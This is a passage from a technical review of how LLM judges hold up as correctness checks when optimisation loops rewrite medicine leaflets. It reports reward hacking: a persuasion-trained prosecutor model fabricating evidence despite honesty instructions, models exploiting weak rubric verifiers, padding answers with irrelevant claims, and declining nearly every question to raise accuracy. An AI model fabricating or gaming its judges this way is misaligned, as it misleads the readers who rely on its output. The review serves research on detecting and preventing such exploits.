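Checking every draft gives the loop the most information, and a weighted sum usually needs it. With a gate, the loop can find the same winner with fewer checks by going through the drafts from most to least readable and stopping at the first one that passes. In the example, it rejects Draft C, accepts Draft B and never checks Draft A. If a quarter of drafts pass, this takes about four checks per round on average. It takes more if the most readable drafts are the most likely to fail, as in the example.

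If the loop checks only the top draft and has no fallback, a failed check wastes the whole round. The loop could fall back on the previous round's draft, but it would still miss a good runner-up such as Draft B.

Checking only the final text requires the fewest checks, but errors can build up before then. If a draft loses its blood-thinner warning in round 3, every later draft may descend from it. The final check can reject the result, but by then every draft that kept the warning may be gone. Small shifts in certainty also accumulate, as they did when Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences. The advantage of a final check is that the judge's errors haven't influenced which drafts survived. A team can therefore check during the search and use a different judge at the end.

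Checks that need little compute can run first. *LazyMem* trained its model with simple rules until enough of its outputs had a valid format, and only then turned on the judge, which needs more compute. For leaflets, a program could first search each draft for key words from the required warning, and the LLM judge would read only the drafts that contained them.

### Showing the judge's findings to the optimiser

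A loop can use the verdict only to select drafts, or it can also show the verdict to the optimiser. Specific findings help more than a bare rejection, because the optimiser can then restore Draft C's missing warning and correct its claim about side effects. But the optimiser may also learn to satisfy the judge without making the text accurate.

Feedback on correctness can become less useful when it is combined with comments on readability. *When Gradients Collide* (Darshan and Divekar, 2026) used TextGrad to improve the prompt of an LLM that rated news summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency with the source. At each step, another LLM read criticisms of the ratings and suggested changes to the prompt. When each request for suggestions covered one criterion, the suggestions scored 9.0 out of 10 for focus on that criterion. When one request covered all four, the score fell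 to 3.7, and the suggestions about consistency lost the most focus.

In six of the ten set-ups, no revised prompt did better than the original, which only asked for a rating from 1 to 5. Some set-ups got much worse without a gate to reject revisions that had larger errors on separate cases. In one, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step. The gate stopped this decline but usually brought no improvement. A gate can only accept or reject what the optimiser writes, so it can't make up for poor suggestions.

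Darshan and Divekar also combined the best instructions for each criterion in one prompt. The correlation for consistency fell from 0.363 with a separate prompt to 0.105 with the combined one. These experiments optimised a judge's prompt, not a writer's, so they are only indirect evidence about leaflets. They still suggest giving the correctness judge its own prompt and sending its findings to the optimiser separately from the comments on readability.

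### A prompt search with two scores

*CriSPO* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimised prompts for summarising news, council meetings, chat messages and doctor-patient conversations. Its main score was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. CriSPO works much like OPRO, but an LLM also criticises each prompt's summaries and suggests changes.

They then added AlignScore, a trained checker that scores a summary's consistency with its source from 0 to 100. They left the optimised prompt as it was and added a short suffix, which at first told the model that every word must be faithful to the input. The loop rewrote only this suffix. It ranked each version on ROUGE-1 and on AlignScore, then used the average of the two ranks. He and colleagues tested this with Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model:

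| Prompt | Average ROUGE-1 | Average AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for ROUGE-1 only | 45.1 | 66.0 |
| With the first version of the suffix | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Whole prompt optimised for both scores | 45.1 | 66.7 |
| Only the suffix optimised for both scores | 44.9 | 70.3 |

Optimising the suffix raised consistency by 4.3 points with almost no loss in ROUGE-1. It also did better than optimising the whole prompt, perhaps because the main prompt was already good and the loop couldn't make it worse. However, most of the gain came from the news articles, where AlignScore rose from 66.5 to 78.1. The other three tasks gained 1.8 points on average. AlignScore was also the score the loop optimised, and the study's human ratings didn't test whether the new summaries were more accurate.

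Averaging the ranks can't separate the three leaflet drafts, because each has an average rank of 2. For readability, C is first, B second and A third, and for correctness the order is reversed. Ranks also treat the tiny gap in correctness between A and B as equal to the dangerous gap between B and C. Averaging ranks avoids having to put two different scores on one scale, but it doesn't protect accuracy as a gate does.

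The extended version of *CriSPO* (2024) also reports AlignScores for prompts optimised only for ROUGE-1. On council meetings, Claude 3 Sonnet's ROUGE-1 score rose from 31.2 with a hand-written prompt to 47.4, while its AlignScore fell from 71.9 to 49.9. AlignScore is higher for summaries that copy the source closely, and the human-written summaries average only 51.4, so part of the fall may have come from imitating their freer style rather than from lost accuracy. The three runs also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 16.8 points. With Mistral 7B, ROUGE-1 rose by 13 points and AlignScore didn't change.

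Because human-written summaries score low, a gate at an AlignScore of 60 would reject the average human summary of these meetings, while the average summary from the hand-written prompt would pass easily. A team can avoid this by running the judge on expert-approved texts before setting a threshold.

### Training a prosecutor to persuade

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies for false claims by training the weights of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They used 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, held between 1674 and 1913. Each came with a fixed list of evidence. The model being trained was the prosecutor, and a larger LLM was the juror. Over three rounds, the prosecutor presented arguments and the juror estimated the probability of guilt. The reward was

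final belief − starting belief + a small bonus for correct format

In the harder version, the juror started with a belief of 0.1 and had instructions to be stubborn. Over 100 training steps, the average increase in the juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub, although the latest trials in the collection are from 1913. The prompt had told the model to be honest about what it presented. Fabrication also increased in two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

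The set-up made fabrication unusually effective. The juror couldn't see the evidence list, much as the readers in *Moloch's Bargain* couldn't see the source. The juror was also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. A real jury would probably be harder to fool, but someone reading a medicine leaflet may trust it as much as the juror trusted the prosecutor.

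Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor a list of 31 legitimate strategies and 11 forbidden ones. The forbidden strategies included giving false information, misrepresenting evidence and telling the juror what to believe. They also trained some models on 614 *clean demonstrations*, which were example games with no forbidden strategies. Both measures helped at the start, but the models soon went back to forbidden strategies when training rewarded only the change in belief. The models' written reasoning showed that they could identify which strategies were forbidden.

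The next remedy changed the reward. An LLM auditor compared the arguments with the evidence, and the model lost 0.3 for each kind of forbidden strategy it had used. After 200 steps, these were the results:

| Training with the penalty | Model | Fall in forbidden strategies per game | Increase in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| No demonstrations | 8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
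| Clean demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | 4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Clean demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | 8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The penalty more than halved the use of forbidden strategies but limited the gain in persuasion. Without it, the persuasive effect rose by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Clean demonstrations from a stronger model improved both results, probably because they showed the prosecutor honest arguments it wouldn't have found by itself. Demonstrations the models wrote themselves made little difference by the end of training.

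Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove, perhaps partly because of the form of the penalty. It was a flat 0.3 for using any false information, so six fabricated claims were penalised no more than one. A fabrication that raised the juror's belief by more than 0.3 was also still worth making. A separate penalty for each false claim would have removed the first weakness, and a gate would have removed both.

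In a check of 30 games, people agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts. However, the same auditor set the penalties and measured the improvement, so the true reduction could be smaller if the models learned to avoid detection.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether models would fabricate less if they were better at recognising fabrications. The models had become worse at this during the original training, so they may have made some false claims without recognising them as false. The researchers added a second training task, labelling claims as true or false. The examples included real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail changed and the models' own fabrications. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used forbidden strategies about as often as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced the use of forbidden strategies without making the models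 much better at spotting fabrications.

This result is about the writer's own knowledge. The reward still depended only on the juror's belief and the format, so the model got no extra reward for leaving out a claim it recognised as false. The experiment doesn't test an outside gate, which can reject a false claim whether or not the writer knows it is false. The penalty is closer to such a gate, because an outside auditor's findings affected the reward.

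A gate that rejects any game containing a fabrication would probably have had to be in place from the start. If fabrications occur at random and average one per game, about 37% of games (e^−1) have none, which leaves plenty to reward. If they average six per game, only about 0.2% (e^−6) have none, and the gate would reject almost everything.

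## Whether the correctness check survives optimisation

A correctness check stops only the errors that its judge detects, and an optimisation loop gives the judge many chances to miss one. If false drafts also tend to score higher, a single missed error can decide which draft wins.

### Fifty false drafts and one judge

Suppose a correctness judge wrongly passes 5% of false leaflets. If a loop writes 50 false drafts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

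1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The harm depends on how the false drafts score for readability. Suppose the loop also writes 50 accurate drafts and the judge passes 90% of them. On average, 45 accurate drafts and 2.5 false ones pass. If readability is unrelated to accuracy, the most readable of these drafts is false about 5% of the time. If every false draft is more readable than every accurate one, perhaps because it leaves out the warnings, the loop selects a false draft whenever one passes, which happens 92% of the time. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the check gives the least protection against errors that raise the score, which are the ones the loop selects for.

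A judge's errors on similar drafts are rarely independent. If the 50 false drafts consist of ten groups of five near-copies, and the judge gives near-copies the same verdict, the chance that at least one false draft passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If all 50 contain the same false sentence and the verdict depends only on that sentence, the chance is 5%, but if one draft passes, all 50 do. An optimiser that receives the verdicts can then reuse the sentence, or write it into a prompt that produces every later leaflet.

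Wu and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can flip a verdict, so when an optimiser rewords a rejected claim and tries again, the check's errors become more independent from one attempt to the next.

A second judge helps less when it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose a draft must pass two judges, each of which passes 5% of false drafts. If their errors are independent, both pass a given false draft 0.25% of the time, and at least one of 50 false drafts gets through 12% of the time. If half of the drafts that fool one judge also fool the other, the figure rises to 72%. If the same drafts fool both, it is 92%, the same as with one judge.

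### Why a test on ordinary text can miss the problem

A judge that agrees closely with trusted labels on ordinary examples can still make a few exploitable mistakes. Wahi points out that such mistakes can be too rare to affect the judge's measured accuracy and yet dominate the optimised output. Suppose a certain phrase always fools the judge, and one ordinary draft in 1,000 contains it. A test on 200 ordinary drafts would have an 82% chance of including none with the phrase. A loop that runs for 50 rounds of 16 drafts would have a 55% chance of producing the phrase at least once by chance, and would keep it if it raised the score.

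*EvoRS* (2026) therefore concludes from a review of earlier research that researchers must test a judge on the responses that optimisation produces, as well as on a fixed set.

Even a test during optimisation can end too early. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3-4B, against an LLM judge with a known flaw. The judge's score included a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a set format or praise of the response itself. They measured quality by the same judge's score without the bonus.

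The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight combinations of feature and task. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. On the instruction-following task, it took 116 steps with favoured words and 478 with self-praise. Exploitation tended to start sooner when the feature was already common in good answers, possibly because training reinforced the two together, but six cases are too few to be sure. A judge that looks sound after 100 steps may still have a flaw that the model has not yet found.

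### A weak judge and a strong one

The most detailed evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the weights of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". An LLM judge, which they call the *verifier*, marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share marked as met.

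The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more advanced models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel models marked as not met.

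| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Match with medical experts' verdicts (macro-F1, out of 100) | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On ordinary medical answers, the weak verifier was only about four points worse than the strong one at matching the experts. The gap became large under optimisation, and by the end of training the panel judged almost two-thirds of the weak verifier's new medical credits wrong.

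Factors other than hacking can raise the exploitation rate. It was already 39% at the first measurement, although the weak verifier had wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria before training. Many criteria whose verdict has just changed are borderline, so their error rate would be high even without hacking. The rate can also rise because real improvements run out.

The answers also stopped improving on other measures. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the verifier's own score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem under the weak verifier,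 with exploitation rates that again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The remaining 15–21% under the strong verifier may overstate its errors. On the medical experts' test cases, the verifier matched the human verdicts about as well as the panel members did (80.2, against 79.7 to 80.9). Some of the disagreements could therefore be the panel's mistakes, although a credit counted as a disagreement only if all three members rejected it.

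### How answers passed without meeting the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues used an LLM to sort 53,447 wrong credits into three types. The leaflet examples here are invented:

- **Partial compound (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some. A leaflet has to mention stomach bleeding and say when to see a doctor, but it passes with only the first.
- **Implicit as explicit (35%).** The verifier infers something the answer never states. A leaflet tells people on blood thinners to "talk to your doctor", and the verifier credits it with telling them not to take the medicine.
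- **Imprecise verification (29%).** The answer covers the right topic but makes a different claim. A sentence about bleeding gums counts as a warning about stomach bleeding.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. This suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistake less often. However, OpenAI made both verifiers, and the same LLM classified all the errors, so the similarity is weak evidence about judges from other companies.

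All three types could defeat the reverse check, which looks for each required warning in the draft. Splitting "mentions bleeding and says when to see a doctor" into two requirements should reduce partial credit. Making the judge quote the sentence that meets each requirement would probably reveal some of the content it had inferred.

### A better judge with an incomplete checklist

An accurate judge can still reward worse text if its checklist leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

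| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the factual correctness scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four incorrect claims. The typical answer therefore gained roughly one error.

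The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As answers met more of the criteria that reward content, they made more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the share that were incorrect hardly changed.

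These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a rebalanced rubric to test the explanation. The instructions for judging without a rubric may also have influenced the overall preference, because they favoured a short, fully accurate answer over a longer list with several mistakes. The fall in factual correctness is more convincing because the judges rated correctness separately, and all three found the fall.

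A list of required warnings is this kind of rubric, since it rewards a leaflet only for what the leaflet contains. A loop that used only the list could pass every item by adding text, including false text. The loop therefore also has to run the usual check of the draft against the source.

### When factuality is the reward

If the problem is too little weight on errors, one response is to reward factuality directly. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods for making LLMs more factual. On the tests used for all five, none substantially improved on the model before retraining. The researchers used less training than the original studies, so the methods may work better at full scale, but the methods' rewards have weaknesses that more training would not remove.

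FactGRPO, which rewards supported claims, bases most of its reward on

S / (1 + T)

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that the evidence supports. An answer with four claims, all true, earns 4/5, or 0.80. An answer with twenty claims, two of them false, earns 18/21, or 0.86. Padding pays too. If an answer has ten claims and one is false, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises its reward from 0.82 to 0.90. A separate term for relevance is supposed to prevent this, but it contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

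In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, answers with more irrelevant claims earned higher rewards, and 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one such claim. The reward can therefore be exploited, but these results don't show that training exploited it. The run used about a tenth of the original training, its average reward barely changed, and irrelevant claims were about as common with the other methods that produced long answers. FactGRPO's developers reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while in the reproduction it rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%. Longer training could bring real gains, more padding or both.

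Rewards can also favour answers that say almost nothing. KnowRL, another of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Declining to answer is therefore better whenever p is below two-thirds. In several of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model ended up declining almost every question, although this did not happen with the complete method at its published settings.

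The reported accuracy of KnowRL's released model on 500 short factual questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But this measure excludes questions the model declines to answer, and the share it declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. The model got 9 of 449 attempts right before training and 2 of 35 afterwards.

One remedy is to count missing facts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, compare each answer with a checklist of verified facts and mark every fact as consistent, contradicted or missing. Two of their rewards are

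precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)

recall = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)

Draft C has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3 on a checklist of the dose, the risk of stomach bleeding and the blood-thinner warning. Deleting the draft's claim that there are no side effects raises precision to 1 but leaves recall at 1/3, so a loop that maximised only precision would give the shorter draft a perfect score.

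Li and colleagues found that rewarding only the share of supported claims consistently led models to leave out facts. A combined reward, which also included a trained model's estimate of whether each claim was true, gave the best balance of precision and recall. Li and colleagues built each checklist of facts from verified claims in eight of the original model's answers, so it can't include a fact the model never mentions. A company simplifying a leaflet can take the checklist from the approved text instead.

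### Changing the judge

**Other model families.** A judge from another company can catch errors that are specific to the judge inside the optimisation loop. Mahmoud and colleagues detected the weak verifier's failures this way. But they used their panel only to measure the results, so their experiments don't show how well it would have worked as the reward. Wahi warns that the judges on a panel can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, and that repeated optimisation against the panel can expose these weaknesses. A team that uses several judges should keep at least one out of the loop.

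**Hiding the editing history.** Pan and colleagues' judge stayed close to human ratings when it scored each essay in a new conversation, but that judge never guided the edits. Limiting what the optimiser learns about the judge may matter as much as hiding the editing history from the judge. Wahi describes a prompt-optimisation system in which the optimiser could revise a rejected change up to three times, with the reviewer's earlier objections still in its context. Wahi concedes that a change accepted on the third attempt may be a real improvement or may only be better at satisfying that reviewer. Capping the number of attempts limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

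**Varying the criteria.** If the judge always rewards the same criteria, a trick that satisfies one of them raises the score every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removed some of the criteria from the reward at each step of training the model's weights. The judge scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were still comparable. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the results on separate tests.

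When training used all the criteria, the score that the stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions peaked at 67.5% and fell to about 46% by step 600. With half of the criteria removed at each step, the score peaked at 69.8% but still fell to about 53%. Over the last third of training, removing criteria raised the average score by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine.

Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the whole task. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad also did worse than no change. Near-duplicate criteria weaken random removal, because if three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a block raises that to 50%, and this version did better still.

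Nobody seems to have tested this for leaflet prompts. If it works there, a loop could vary the readability criteria during the search, but the final check should include every safety requirement. Otherwise, a draft could pass without the blood-thinner warning because that round's criteria left it out.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), an LLM periodically reads a model's responses during training and looks for bad habits that the scorer seems to reward. The LLM writes a penalty for each habit, and a judge applies the penalties to all later responses. In experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing, training with the original scorer alone kept raising the score, but results on outside tests eventually declined. With the penalties, training stayed useful for longer and the final results were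 better.

This is more encouraging than Wahi's attempts to repair a judge by rewriting its rubric, which brought no gain. One difference is that Baldo and colleagues base each repair on what the optimised model is currently writing. Repairs can also fit a few examples too closely. After Wahi tuned a code judge on 15 software directories, the judge matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Most of the ratings in the full set came from another model, which may explain part of the drop.

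Repairing the judge also makes old scores out of date. If a prompt loop keeps a pool of earlier candidates, it has to rescore them with the repaired judge. Otherwise a candidate that exploited the old flaw could stay ranked first with a score it would no longer get.

### Keeping some evidence outside the loop

A *protected holdout* is a set of cases that the optimiser has no access to. In Wahi's system, the LLMs that diagnosed failures and wrote new prompts were not given the held-out cases, and the loop recorded only the overall pass rate on them. Most of these holdouts had four to eight cases, so one case changed the pass rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. A holdout of that size can reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a small loss.

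New cases can reveal that a prompt has memorised details of its training leaflets, but only another judge or a person will notice that the prompt exploits the original judge. Even an overall pass rate reveals information when a team uses it repeatedly, so Wahi recommends a final set of cases that nobody has used before.

A *canary case* is a test that no honest answer should pass. One of Wahi's contract tests contained one by accident, because its reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious breach of policy. Agents passed it, which revealed that they had access to the expected answers. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. A pass is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, since it could come from coincidence or a software fault. A canary can also miss an exploit that doesn't affect it. Canary results should not count towards the ordinary quality score.

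Canaries of this kind detect leaked answers, but they don't show whether a correctness judge accepts false leaflets. To test this, a team can plant errors in the loop's current best drafts, for example by changing "two tablets" to "ten tablets" or deleting a warning. The judge should reject every altered version. Current drafts are better for this test than a fixed set of old ones because they contain the wording the loop now selects. A judge that catches every planted error may still miss a kind that nobody thought to plant.

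People can find errors that no one anticipated. In Wahi's code-rating experiment, human review revealed that the loop had chosen a placeholder instead of a rubric. Reviewers should concentrate on winning texts, because errors that help a draft win are more common there than in a random sample of drafts. If they check 59 randomly chosen winners and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of winners contain an error they would recognise, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing common errors, but ruling out rare ones takes much more work. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, reviewers would need to check 299 winners and find no errors.

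The outputs of an optimised prompt need checking even when a reviewer has read and approved the prompt. Over about 50 rounds, Wahi's system reversed six prompt changes that an LLM reviewer had approved, because the pass rate fell in testing. In one case the rate fell from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Outside evidence can also show when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training verifier's score was highest at or near the end, but with the weak verifier, the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Continuing past the peak lowered the panel's score by about 2 points in their medical run, whereas the science model in *Rubric Dropout* lost more than 20 points. That model scored 67.5% at its peak without dropout and about 53% at step 600 with it, so stopping in time would have helped more than varying the criteria.

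HedgeTune needs trusted scores to find its stopping point, and running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalisation gap*. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The gap is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to those answers without the rubric, minus the average it assigns with the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and they tested it only in weight training.

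None of these signals would have prevented the decline in factual correctness under the strong verifier. In that medical run, the panel's score and the self-internalisation gap kept improving until close to the end, and the HealthBench score held near its peak. Yet when the panel judged without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model. The panel's score and the gap both relied on the training rubric, and HealthBench's criteria also mostly give credit for what an answer contains. Deciding when to stop a leaflet loop therefore requires at least one measure that doesn't come from the same checklist, such as readers' answers to comprehension questions or a pharmacist's review of the whole leaflet.
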